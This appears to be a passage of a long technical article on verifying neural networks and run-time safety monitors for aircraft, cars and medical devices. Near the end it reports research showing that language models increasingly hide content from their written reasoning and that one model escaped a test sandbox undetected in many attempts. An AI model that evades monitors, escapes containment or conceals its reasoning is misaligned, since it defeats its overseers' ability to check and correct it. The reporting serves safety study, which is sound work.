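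Splitting makes large networks slow to verify. A neuron of this type is either off (its value is 0) or on, and if it could be either within the range, the tool may have to consider both cases. Each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks in the standard test set has 300 neurons, which gives about 10⁹⁰ combinations. Good tools rule out nearly all of them in bulk, but every added neuron can double the work.

Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, measured how network size affected verification time for two networks trained for the same collision-avoidance task. An existing tool checked one property in 0.6 seconds on a network with 250 neurons and in 171 seconds on one with 700. The second network had less than three times as many neurons but took about 275 times as long. Verifying such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every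 case.

### Current limits

In 2017, Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, one of the first practical tools for this work, and tried it on the ACAS Xu networks. Some checks took days and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools have since settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of about two minutes for each. They proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

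| What the network does | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Problems the best tools settled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives collision-avoidance advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Predicts the remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 of 62 |
| Draws a car at a given distance, then estimates the distance | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Sorts small photographs into 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

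How hard it is to prove properties of a network depends on more than its number of parameters. Tools did better on networks of up to 68 million parameters with five varying inputs than on much smaller networks that take whole photographs as input. The photograph problems were also harder by design, because the team that proposed them, which also develops the winning tool, had left out images that a simple method could handle.

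The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters. NVIDIA's in-car student model, Alpamayo 2 Edge, has about 19 times as many and processes video. Training a smaller student doesn't make proof feasible if the student is still that large.

Verification tools can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer and another tool had 94. The organisers hope to eventually require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check, which would remove most of this risk. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no incorrect answers, and its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. A large model can therefore help with an audit too, if someone checks the tool it writes.

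### Safe advice and safe flights

Each ACAS Xu property concerns a single piece of advice. Engineers call these open-loop properties because they leave out what the aircraft does next. A closed-loop property, such as "the aircraft never collide", covers the whole encounter, in which the aircraft turns, the situation changes, and the network advises again a second later. A network could satisfy every open-loop property, and its advice could still lead to a collision through a series of individually reasonable turns.

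Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove the closed-loop property for the 45 networks. They made the task as easy for the system as they could. The intruder flew straight at constant speed, the sensors were perfect, and the drone obeyed every instruction immediately and exactly. They worked backwards from the collisions:

1. Take a small group of situations in which the aircraft are already too close.
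2. For each possible instruction, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Keep only the earlier positions in which the networks would actually have given that instruction.
4. Repeat until no positions are left, or until the aircraft are more than ten nautical miles apart, where the system isn't yet active.

If every group runs out of positions, no encounter can end in a collision. To keep step 3 manageable, Bak and Tran rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running the networks. A proof would therefore apply only to a version of the system that rounds its inputs. But when they found collisions, they replayed them on the original networks, without rounding, to make sure the collisions were real.

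The search usually found a collision in less than a minute. In one case, the drone was already moving out of the path of an aircraft behind it, and the networks turned it back. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, as the other aircraft's bearing passed directly behind the drone. The bearing jumps there from −180° to 180°, and Bak and Tran suspect that this jump in the input caused the switch.

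The networks had looked as good as the table because simulations rarely produce these encounters. Bak and Tran also simulated random encounters under their own ideal conditions. When both aircraft were at the same altitude, about 17 in 1.5 million encounters ended with them too close. When they started at different altitudes and converged, about one in 21 million did. A low average rate can also hide collisions that the system itself causes, as in the first example.

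The analysis covered the networks but not the original table, so it doesn't show how many of these collisions came from the compression. The table might have given the same bad advice in some of those cases.

Bak and Tran did prove safety for part of the range. If the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the rounded version of the system never lets the aircraft get too close. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. In principle, a developer could write such a limit into the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work, but this one is of little use because 1,000 feet per second is about 680 miles per hour.

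Earlier closed-loop proofs also depended on narrow assumptions. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) studied two simplified, openly published systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. For the turning system, they divided the possible situations into 74 million cells, used a verification tool to find every instruction the networks could give in each cell, and traced where the aircraft could go next. They proved that the aircraft always stayed at least 1,046 feet apart, though analyzing the networks alone took 227 hours of processor time.

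That proof assumed fixed speeds and exact turn rates, and it failed when turn rates could vary even slightly or when sensors could be off by up to 5%. In the analysis of the climbing system, a three-second pilot delay was enough to make collisions possible, because the networks kept reversing their advice while the pilot was still following the old instruction. A rule against reversing more than once restored the proof. A failed proof leaves the developer without a guarantee in the conditions that real pilots and sensors produce, but the system may still be safe, because the method overestimates where the aircraft could go.

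These results also show that a network can be proved safe without copying its table exactly. The climbing networks matched their table on only 94.9% of entries, but Julian and Kochenderfer could still prove them safe under the stated assumptions. Nor would an exact match guarantee safety, since the network would reproduce any flaws in the table.

### Storing the exceptions

If a network has only a few inputs, exhaustive testing is a simpler way to check it than analysing its neurons. Jia and Rinard round every input to the nearest point on a grid before it reaches the network, which leaves only 860,672 possible combinations of inputs. A computer can try them all in under a second. This amounts to a proof of any open-loop property, because every real situation rounds to one of the tested combinations. The method works for networks of any design and avoids the small arithmetic errors that can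 make other tools give wrong results.

However, the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With 40 values per input, five inputs give about 100 million combinations and ten give about 10¹⁶. Checking every combination of ten inputs at a million per second would take more than 300 years.

Exhaustive testing finds the network's mistakes but doesn't correct them. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, published a remedy in August, building on a design from 2021. A Safety Net is a network together with a list of its errors:

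1. Train the network on every entry in the table.
2. Run it on every entry and compare its advice with the table's.
3. Wherever they differ, store the table's advice in a list.
4. In flight, round the situation to the nearest grid point and look for it in the list. If it is there, use the stored advice, and otherwise run the network.

The combined system agrees with the table at every grid point, however bad the network is. A worse network only makes the list longer. Christensen and colleagues deliberately trained and tested on the same data. This was the right choice because the table contains every case the network will ever receive, though it would normally be a serious mistake.

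They built Safety Nets for updated versions of the two simplified systems that Julian and Kochenderfer had studied.

| | Turning system | Climbing system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the list of exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

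Christensen and colleagues compare the totals with the four gibibytes that the full ACAS X table needs, which makes the turning system about 860 times smaller and the climbing system 18 times smaller. This comparison overstates the savings because the simplified systems have much smaller tables of their own. Julian and Kochenderfer report table sizes of 40.6 megabytes for the turning system and 1.22 gigabytes for the climbing system, so the real savings are closer to eightfold and fivefold.

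Even those tables hold a score for every option, whereas the Safety Nets return only the best option. Storing just the best advice for each grid point, at one byte each, would take about 2 MiB for the turning system and 35 MiB for the climbing system, which is less than the Safety Nets use. Christensen and colleagues expect more efficient storage to cut the climbing system's Safety Net to about 20 MiB, so the method could still save space there, and it might save more on the full-scale tables, which are far larger. But full-scale systems also use the scores, which these Safety Nets discard, to handle several intruders and uncertain sensor readings. The study is better evidence that a developer can guarantee that a student agrees with its teacher than that a network is needed.

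The guarantee applies only at the grid points, because the table has no answers to compare with anywhere else. In the turning system, the grid has a bearing every 9 degrees, so rounding can shift the intruder by up to 4.5 degrees, which at a distance of 30,000 feet is more than 2,300 feet to one side. The system then gives the table's advice for the rounded position, which isn't necessarily the best advice for the real one. The 2021 design covered the space between grid points by using verification tools on whole regions, but only for one pair of speeds and for aircraft already at the same altitude.

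Safety Nets remove the errors that compression added, but they don't answer the closed-loop question either. A separate proof is needed to show that the table's own advice always prevents collisions.

### Why a large teacher is different

Engineers used the ACAS X table to train the network, but the table also gave the required advice for every situation on the grid. They could therefore state exactly what counted as correct and check the network against it. A proof requires such a statement, called a specification.

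A large vision or language model can label any image a developer gives it, but it doesn't provide a specification, because it can't list all possible images and some of its labels will be wrong. To prove that the student always agrees with the teacher, the verification tool would have to analyse the teacher's billions of parameters too, and a successful proof would guarantee that the student had copied the teacher's mistakes.

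The developer also can't simply write down what the car must do. "No pedestrian is hit" is clear to a person, but a property of a camera network has to be a condition on pixels, so the developer would need a formula that separates every image with a pedestrian in the car's path from every image without one. Anyone who had that formula would already have a perfect pedestrian detector and wouldn't need the network. The closed-loop version would also need exact limits on how pedestrians move, which are much harder to set than limits on how fast an aircraft can turn.

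A partial solution is to generate the images with a second network. The third row of the competition table is an example. A generator produces a picture of the car ahead from five numbers, one for the distance and four for the surroundings, and the network under test estimates the distance from the picture. The property is then easy to state: the estimate must be close to the distance given to the generator. Researchers have done something similar for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. But the proof covers only pictures the generator can produce. If it never generates a car at night with one broken headlight, the proof doesn't apply to that car. The reality gap therefore limits proofs as well as simulated tests.

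### What can still be proved

The most common property for image networks is local robustness. The developer takes one real image *x*₀ and proves that small changes to its pixels don't change the network's answer:

for every image *x* in which no pixel value differs from *x*₀ by more than ε, category(*x*) = category(*x*₀)

Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained to make such proofs easier. One network sorted small photographs into ten categories with 83.5% accuracy. For 66.0% of the photographs, the tool could prove that the answer was right and would stay right if every pixel value changed by up to 2 levels out of 255. Another network, trained to tolerate changes of 8 levels, was only 57.2% accurate, and the tool found proofs for 35.5% of the photographs. So developers may have to give up a good deal of accuracy to get a network that is easier to verify.

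Local robustness is useful against sensor noise and some deliberate tampering. It doesn't cover a pedestrian who turns around, puts up an umbrella or steps into shadow, since each of these changes many pixels by large amounts. Camera movement is also difficult. In one set of competition problems, the task is to determine whether a network still recognises an object in a room when the camera moves, and the example movements are only 0.01 millimetres and 0.00025 degrees. Each proof also applies to a single image, so it doesn't cover images the developer didn't choose.

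Fixed limits on the output are easier to guarantee. A line of ordinary code after the network can stop a steering command from exceeding 20 degrees, or an insulin pump from delivering more than a set dose. The same code would work equally well after a large model, so this isn't a reason to prefer a student.

Proof adds more when the limit depends on the situation and the inputs are measurements. The competition included networks that predict the remaining life of an aircraft part. Some of the properties required the prediction to stay within a given range whenever the readings were within a given range. Others required monotonicity, meaning that the output must move in the expected direction when an input changes. The best tools settled all 62 problems, proving 45 and finding counterexamples to the other 17. A medical device could use the same kind of property, for example that the insulin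 dose never rises when measured glucose falls and everything else stays the same. A doctor can judge whether that is the right requirement, and it doesn't matter whether the network was trained from a table or a large model.

This favours the same split as readable rules do. Engineers would prove properties of the small network that makes the decision and test the network that interprets the camera image.

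### More test runs for the same money

When proving a property of a student is infeasible, its small size still helps because each test takes less compute. If a model completes *n* independent simulated runs without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate in such runs is below about 3/*n*. A million runs without a failure therefore support a claim of fewer than about three failures per million.

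In *Outcome-Guided Distillation*, the 8-billion-parameter student was nearly seven times as fast as its teacher. If the driving model accounts for most of the cost of a test, the developer could run the student nearly seven million times for the price of a million runs of the teacher. The chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in ten million runs would then rise from about 10% to 49%. The gain is smaller if most of the cost comes from generating the simulated video, which costs the same whichever model is driving.

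The advantage is large for very small networks. Christensen and colleagues' turning system takes about 20 microseconds per decision on a desktop processor. A 100-second encounter needs 100 decisions, so the processor could make every decision for a million such encounters in about 33 minutes.

Random runs are still an inefficient way to find rare failures, as the ACAS Xu collisions showed. A directed search is often better, and it also benefits from a model that takes little compute to run. Bak and Tran's backward search runs the networks without analysing their neurons, so it would work on a network of any size that has a few numerical inputs. Its main limits are the number of situations to try and the compute needed for each one.

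## Deploying the large model with an independent check

Engineers can prove that, in a given range of situations, a small network never turns one aircraft towards another, but there is no comparable proof for a car approaching the burning vehicle in Waymo's example. A system that only detected obstacles would drive past the fire, because the lane beside it is clear. A model with some knowledge of fires can prompt the car to turn around or take another route.

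### Why broad knowledge might prevent accidents

A good driving system seldom makes mistakes in ordinary traffic, so most of its serious errors will probably come from situations it has rarely or never encountered. Nobody can record enough of these situations to train a small model on each one. A large model may not need the recordings, because its general training data include pictures and descriptions of fires, floods and police roadblocks. A small model trained by the large one may lose some of this knowledge, and deploying the large model itself avoids that loss.

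NVIDIA's results for Alpamayo 2 Super support part of this argument:

| Test | Alpamayo 2 Super (34 billion parameters) | Alpamayo 1.5 (10 billion) | General-purpose models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions about driving scenes (LingoQA), higher is better | 79.2 | 74.2 | Qwen3-VL, 32 billion: 72.2; Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion: 62.2 |
| Reasoning about driving, higher is better | 0.433 | 0.414 | GPT-5.5: 0.502 |

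The larger driving model answered questions about scenes better than the smaller one, but their path errors were almost the same. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI did not build for driving, had the best reasoning score, which suggests that broad training helps with interpretation. Size alone doesn't explain the results, because the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model did worse than a newer one less than half as large. None of these models is a student of another in the table, so the comparison is only indirect evidence of what distillation loses. In medicine, the student in *SHIELD* fell short of its teacher, but the task was finding personal details in notes, not diagnosing rare diseases.

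Waymo's research model EMMA, built on Gemini, turned camera images directly into planned paths. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, the EMMA paper showed that such models handle complex scenes, such as a police officer directing traffic around a crash, much better than older systems made of many separate parts. But EMMA was poor at judging positions in space and expensive to run, and Waymo said it faced challenges for use on real roads.

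### What Tesla and Wayve argue

Tesla and the British company Wayve favour a single network that turns sensor data into driving actions. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said the company's earlier modular software was "so much easier to debug", but that "codifying human values was really difficult". For example, a driver who crosses a solid line to give a cyclist more room is weighing the cyclist's safety against a traffic rule, and it is hard to write down in advance how much each should count. Tesla replaced its old code with a network that learns such trade-offs from data.

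Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, said his company had rejected the traditional approach of splitting driving into components and designing most of them by hand. Wayve argues that its network adapts more easily to new cities. Both companies also appeal to the "bitter lesson", the observation that simple designs with more data and computing power have often beaten designs that rely on human expertise.

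Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that a single network like EMMA makes it easy to get started but is "wildly inadequate to go to full autonomy safely and at scale". He is concerned about proving safety as well as about speed and accuracy, since engineers can test a component separately if they know what it is supposed to do. For instance, they can check whether the object detector has found everything in a scene.

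The disagreement may be smaller than it sounds. Waymo trains its components together as one network, and Wayve's diagram of its system includes a "safety expert sub-system", although Understanding AI could find no details of how it works. The article gives no parameter counts for the models in Tesla's or Wayve's cars.

### How a run-time check works

A developer doesn't have to trust a large model completely to deploy it. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness during a tight turn, and the aircraft fell more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. A system called Auto GCAS detected the impending crash, levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Nobody can formally verify a pilot, but Auto GCAS could save the aircraft because it didn't depend on the pilot being right. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues,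 2021) uses this rescue to introduce the general method, called run time assurance.

With a learned model in the pilot's place, each cycle goes roughly as follows:

1. The model proposes an action, such as a path for the next few seconds.
2. A monitor predicts where the action would take the vehicle and tests the result against physical limits and, for a car, traffic law.
3. The monitor checks that a simpler backup controller could still reach a safe state from there.
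4. If the proposal passes both tests, the vehicle carries it out unchanged.
5. If it fails either test, the backup takes over and, for example, brakes to a stop.

Step 3 is necessary because a vehicle can be doomed before it breaks any limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but nothing can stop it from doing so. They therefore distinguish the states that satisfy the limits now from the smaller set of states in which the vehicle can go on satisfying them. For a car heading towards a wall, the second set is:

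*v* × *t* + *v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *d*

Here *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before the brakes act, *a* the braking deceleration and *d* the distance to the wall. At 15 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 6 metres per second squared, the car needs about 22 metres to stop. The monitor has to intervene before *d* falls below that.

For simple vehicles, engineers can work out the whole safe set in advance. For more complicated ones, the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre from the predicted position and check whether it ends safely. This is usually easier and works better in a changing environment, but predictions become less reliable the further ahead they extend. Some designs change the proposed action by the smallest amount that keeps the vehicle safe, instead of switching to a backup.

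### From Simplex to an aviation standard

The switching design goes back to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues proposed in 1998. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical systems and update control software while it was running. If the new controller misbehaved, an older, well-understood one took over. In 2001, Lui Sha described the idea in an aerospace setting as "using simplicity to control complexity".

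*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces the later history of the approach. Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory called it "run time assurance" in 2013, and a 2015 study added systems with several monitors and backups. ASTM, an international standards organisation, published its first standard for it in 2017, covering unmanned aircraft. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) replaced that standard. The new version may also apply to parts of manned aircraft, and its worked examples include Auto GCAS and a machine-learning autopilot.

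The standard uses the term "complex function" for the part that nobody can fully verify. It surrounds this part with a safety monitor, a switch, one or more recovery functions, and an input manager that checks incoming data. These components must meet the assurance level that the complex function's job would require. If an error in that job could be catastrophic, they need level A, the most rigorous, even though the model inside doesn't.

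Developers also have to examine every condition in which the model is meant to operate, such as each speed and altitude, and confirm that a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, they must add it or prohibit the model's use in that condition.

ASTM presents this as "an alternative to design-time assurance". It is attractive for a large model because the verification work depends on the monitor and the backup, so it doesn't grow with the number of parameters. A developer could replace a 10-billion-parameter model with a 34-billion-parameter one without repeating most of that work. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that the method should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

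### What the guarantee assumes

If the vehicle starts in a safe state and the monitor and backup work as specified, the vehicle stays within the stated limits whatever the model proposes. Such a proof covers every version of the model, current and future, which no audit of a student can do. However, the guarantee holds only if the proof's assumptions are true.

The monitor needs accurate positions for the objects around the car. If it places a wall 30 metres away and the wall is 20 metres away, it will approve a speed from which the car can't stop in time. It also needs an accurate model of the vehicle. In the earlier example, a slippery road that halves the car's braking increases the stopping distance from 22 metres to about 40, so a monitor designed for a dry road would act much too late. Engineers can allow for the worst plausible road, but the car will then slow down or stop far more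 often than necessary.

The system must also be able to reach a safe state in time. A car can usually stop, and an aeroplane can circle in a clear area. But stopping is dangerous on a level crossing or next to a burning vehicle. If a child runs out from behind a parked van ten metres ahead, a car travelling at 15 metres per second can't stop in time, whichever controller is in charge. The car could only have avoided hitting the child by slowing down earlier, which takes judgement about where children are likely to be.

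The assumptions are much harder to satisfy on a road than in a laboratory because they depend on how other people behave. A monitor can guarantee that the car won't hit a stationary wall, but it can't guarantee that a lorry driver will avoid the car. Any guarantee about traffic has to assume limits on what other drivers will do, and it fails when a driver exceeds them.

Unnecessary interventions are a hazard too. If a monitor tests ten proposals a second and wrongly rejects one in a million, each car will brake for no reason about once every 28 hours of driving.

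The backup can be complex. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, showed that checks during operation can replace an advance proof that the backup is safe. In one of their two case studies, neural networks controlled groups of simulated F-16s and sometimes issued unsafe commands, yet the overall system provably prevented collisions. So a learned backup can be acceptable if engineers have verified the component that approves its commands.

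### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo writes in its ten lessons that its cars have a "separate, AI-based safety system" that checks every path the driving model proposes at run time. The system tests each path against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if the path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo calls this design non-negotiable for driverless cars.

Waymo says its "AI-based" checking layer incorporates reinforcement learning and "reasoning inspired by Generative AI", which raises the question of how the layer itself can be verified. Learned components may interpret the scene while fixed code makes the final comparison with the limits, in which case engineers could verify the code as Simplex requires. If a learned model instead decides whether a path is acceptable, the layer needs the same kind of assurance as the model it supervises, so adding it still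 leaves a learned model to assure. Waymo doesn't say which design it uses. Either way, under the aviation standard, a developer would have to show that the monitor meets the full assurance level.

It's also unclear how independent the validation layer is. In Waymo's description of its Foundation Model, one decoder generates both the car's path and "signals for trajectory validation". The model also produces a compact list of objects, their attributes and the layout of the road, which Waymo says allows powerful safety validation while the car is driving. Checking a path against this list is much easier than checking it against a network's raw output. But if the validation layer relies on the same list as the driving model, both will miss a pedestrian who isn't on it. A layer that processed lidar or radar data separately and made its own decision would not have this weakness, and Waymo's cars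 have the sensors it would need.

Waymo's safety record suggests that the complete system works well. Judging the layer's contribution would require knowing how often it intervenes, how many of those interventions are necessary, and how many dangerous paths it lets through. Waymo gives none of these figures in either post.

### A slow model that advises a fast one

A developer can also limit a large model's authority by letting it advise instead of drive. In Waymo's version, called "thinking fast and slow", the component that fuses sensor data keeps immediate control, while a vision-language model examines the scene more slowly and supplies semantic "hints". Waymo says the vision-language model is slow and also too poor at spatial reasoning to drive by itself. The onboard system is a student model, so its vision-language model is presumably smaller than the one in the data centre.

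The split suits the dangers involved. A car travelling at 15 metres per second has ten seconds to respond to a fire visible from 150 metres away. Even the 78-billion-parameter teacher in *Outcome-Guided Distillation* could finish a twenty-token answer in about nine seconds. The car has well under a second to respond to a child running out from behind a van, but a system doesn't need general knowledge to recognise that it should brake.

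The protection the split gives depends on what a hint can do. If a developer allows hints only to make the car more cautious, for instance by slowing down or choosing another route, a wrong hint causes a delay or a detour, and engineers can test the fast model without hints. If a hint is missing, the car still lacks the information it would have lacked without the advisor. In Waymo's published design, however, both parts feed into a decoder that learned from data how to combine them. This lets the car use hints more flexibly, but the description doesn't rule out a hint that makes the car drive less cautiously.

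### Whether written reasoning makes a model auditable

Some developers answer the criticism that nobody can audit large models by pointing to the explanations these models can write. NVIDIA argues that Alpamayo's reasoning traces help engineers understand why the model made a decision, find difficult cases, and compare a deployed model with its teacher. NVIDIA also uses the traces in Halos, its safety validation process.

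For a trace to count as audit evidence, the stated reason has to be part of what caused the action. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this in October on four driving models. They let each model write its reasoning, changed the text, and had the model plan a path from the altered version. For example, they turned "nudge left" into "nudge right". Because any change of wording can shift the path slightly, they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

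effect of meaning = change in path after altering the meaning − change in path after a paraphrase

Each effect was compared with the change in the path when the cameras were blanked out. In Alpamayo 1.5, altering the text's meaning moved the path 14% to 19% as much as blanking the cameras did. In two research models, AutoVLA and ORION, it moved the path only about 3% as much on average. Deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless filler had a larger effect in those two models, about 16%. So their paths depended more on the presence of some text than on its meaning.

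Manalu and colleagues also compared the direction each model stated with where its own path ended:

| Model | Stated a move left or right | Path ended on the stated side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AutoVLA, on DriveLM scenes | 202 | 187 (93%) |
| AutoVLA, on NVIDIA's scenes | 74 | 66 (89%) |
| Alpamayo 1 | 121 | 59 (49%) |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 155 | 71 (46%) |

For the Alpamayo models, the stated direction predicted the end of the path no better than chance. This probably overstates the mismatch. A car that nudges left around a parked truck may be back in the middle of its lane by the end of the path, and a car that nudges left on a right-hand bend will still end up further to the right. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), which develops a way to compare reasoning with paths while the car is driving, notes that explanations often describe a move relative to the scene, whereas the path is a list of coordinates.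 A model can also describe its path correctly without the description having caused it, so AutoVLA's high scores don't show that its explanations determined its paths.

In another experiment, Manalu and colleagues erased the object that a model had named as its reason from the camera images, and the new explanation no longer mentioned it. This is encouraging because it shows that the text responds to the scene. But the new path didn't always match the new explanation.

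*CausalDriveBench* (2026) found even less evidence that the text affects the path Alpamayo 1.5 plans. It inserted reasons for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration into the same scene, and the planned paths were nearly identical whenever the model had camera images or a record of the car's recent motion. Both studies found that the text falls far short of controlling the path, but they disagree about whether it has a small effect or none, perhaps because they altered it differently.

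*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, explains how this can happen. Some models derive the text and the path separately from the same internal features, so the text can be a plausible account of a decision the model reached another way. The survey also notes that long written reasoning is too slow for real-time driving, so developers train models to do the same reasoning internally. A faster model may keep the performance gained from reasoning but lose whatever connection the explanation had to the decision.

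As one remedy, *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) takes its training explanations from a rule-based planner, using the constraints and safety checks that determined the planner's path. The explanations are therefore true of the planner, but a network trained on them could still learn to produce the text and the path separately. The run-time comparison in *Drive the Thoughts* has a more limited use. A clear contradiction between text and path is a good reason to distrust both, but agreement is much weaker evidence that they can be trusted.

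The written reasoning of general-purpose models is becoming less informative. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before their release. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor these models were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 gives some of the figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without any written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could only solve problems that would take about six. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to.

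*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trend at OpenAI. Base models that predict text better can also reason better without writing out their steps. Training on model-generated data, which is how many student models learn, can increase a model's control over what its reasoning reveals. These results come from language models, and a driving model's one-sentence explanation differs from pages of mathematical working. But they show that a model can do a good deal of computation that a short or empty trace doesn't reveal, and that a developer who upgrades to a better base model may get less informative traces.

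AISI also tested monitors that see only a model's actions. In its weakest simulated sandbox, it ran a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 without the usual safeguards. The model refused in 64% of runs. Of the attempts it carried out, it escaped without setting off an alarm in 45%, compared with under 15% for earlier models. This result is less worrying for a Simplex monitor, which only has to calculate whether the vehicle can still stop. That calculation doesn't depend on what the model intends, whereas AISI's monitors had to recognise suspicious behaviour.

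### What a run-time check misses

A monitor that shares the model's perception can miss the same things, just as a critic can. Suppose that the driving model and the monitor each miss one pedestrian in 10,000 (invented numbers). If their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million cases. If the monitor misses 10% of the pedestrians that the model misses, both fail once in 100,000 cases, which is a thousand times as often. Running two copies of the same network therefore adds very little protection. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends different algorithms or different kinds of sensor, and applies the Simplex idea to perception as well as control. The monitor also has an easier job than the model, because it only needs to detect that something solid is in the way, not recognise it as a pedestrian.

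Errors of meaning are harder to catch because the dangerous action breaks no physical limit. The path past the burning vehicle is clear, legal and smooth. So is a path through a junction with a green light where a police officer is holding up a hand. An engineer can add a rule for police officers, but the monitor then has to recognise hand signals, and each such rule makes it more like the model it is supposed to check. In medicine, nearly all of a diagnostic model's errors are of this kind. A monitor can cap the dose from an insulin pump, but a wrong diagnosis breaks no physical limit, so a doctor has to check it.

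This weakness is also the best argument for deploying the large model. A run-time check removes errors that break physical limits, whichever model makes them. Proof can't remove errors of meaning from a student either, since nobody can write the specification. What remains depends mostly on how many errors of meaning the model makes, and that is where broad knowledge should help. The following invented figures, per ten million situations, assume a check that catches 95% of physical errors and no errors of meaning:

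| | Physical errors | Errors of meaning | Total without a check | Total with the check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large model | 10 | 2 | 12 | 2.5 |
| Student | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10.5 |

Without the check, the student does 1.7 times as much harm as the large model, and with the check it does more than four times as much. The student would match the large model only if its developer found and fixed 80% of its errors of meaning by testing it on rare scenes before release. This conclusion depends heavily on the size of the large model's advantage. If the large model made eight errors of meaning instead of two, fixing 20% of the student's would be enough. NVIDIA reported nearly equal path errors on challenging samples, which is a reason to doubt that the advantage is always large.

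## Approval of aircraft, road vehicles and medical devices

A regulator may have to agree with the developer about which arrangement is safer before the product goes into service. The regulator can examine the finished model, the process that produced it, or both. An opaque teacher is hardly an obstacle if the regulator examines only the finished model. If the review also covers the process, the developer has to justify the teacher's labels, scores and simulations as part of the evidence.

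### What EASA accepts

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) examines both. The current version of its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published in March 2024, covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that act under the full oversight of someone who can override them (Level 2). The guidance isn't binding law, but EASA can apply it to individual projects and is basing new rules on it.

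What EASA will accept depends on the assurance level, which sets how rigorous the evidence must be. Level A applies where a failure could be catastrophic, and level D where its effects would be minor.

| How the model learns | What EASA accepts at first |
| --- | --- |
| From labelled examples (supervised learning) | Levels C and D |
| From unlabelled examples (unsupervised learning) | Level D |
| From rewards (reinforcement learning) | Left for a later issue |
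| Continuously, while in service | Nothing |

EASA excludes levels A and B because operating experience is limited and the agency doesn't yet have accepted ways to meet the hardest requirements at those levels. The exclusion applies to small models as well as large ones. A collision-avoidance system would probably need level A or B, so even the heavily analysed ACAS X networks would be excluded at first.

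Distillation can change which row of the table applies to a project. Large models do much of their learning from unlabelled text and images, and EASA lists large language models among the techniques that later issues of its guidance will cover. A student that learns from a large model's labels is doing supervised learning, which EASA accepts most readily. DAgger is also supervised learning, because the teacher provides the labels even though the student's actions determine which situations are labelled. A student that learns from a critic's rewards, as in Waymo's inner loop, is doing reinforcement learning and falls outside the 2024 guidance.

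So a developer can move a project from an excluded category to an accepted one without anyone examining what the large model learned. This is reasonable if the evidence about the small model is good enough by itself, but it would be a loophole if the developer relied on the large model's knowledge for situations in which nobody had tested the small one.

EASA also describes something close to distillation. A developer with an unsupervised model can label the data, train a supervised model to mirror the first one, and use the second model as evidence about the first to meet some of the requirements. But student models often copy their teachers imperfectly, so the developer also needs to measure how closely the two models agree, especially in the situations that matter for safety.

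### What the teacher adds to the evidence

EASA's main concept is learning assurance, meaning planned work to show that the developer has found and corrected the errors in a learning process. Several of its requirements affect a developer who uses a large teacher:

| What EASA requires | What it means when a large model is the teacher |
| --- | --- |
| Labels must meet stated quality requirements, whether people or software produced them | The developer has to measure the teacher's errors |
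| Engineers must be able to trace each dataset to its source and reproduce each processing step | The developer has to keep the teacher's exact version, instructions and settings |
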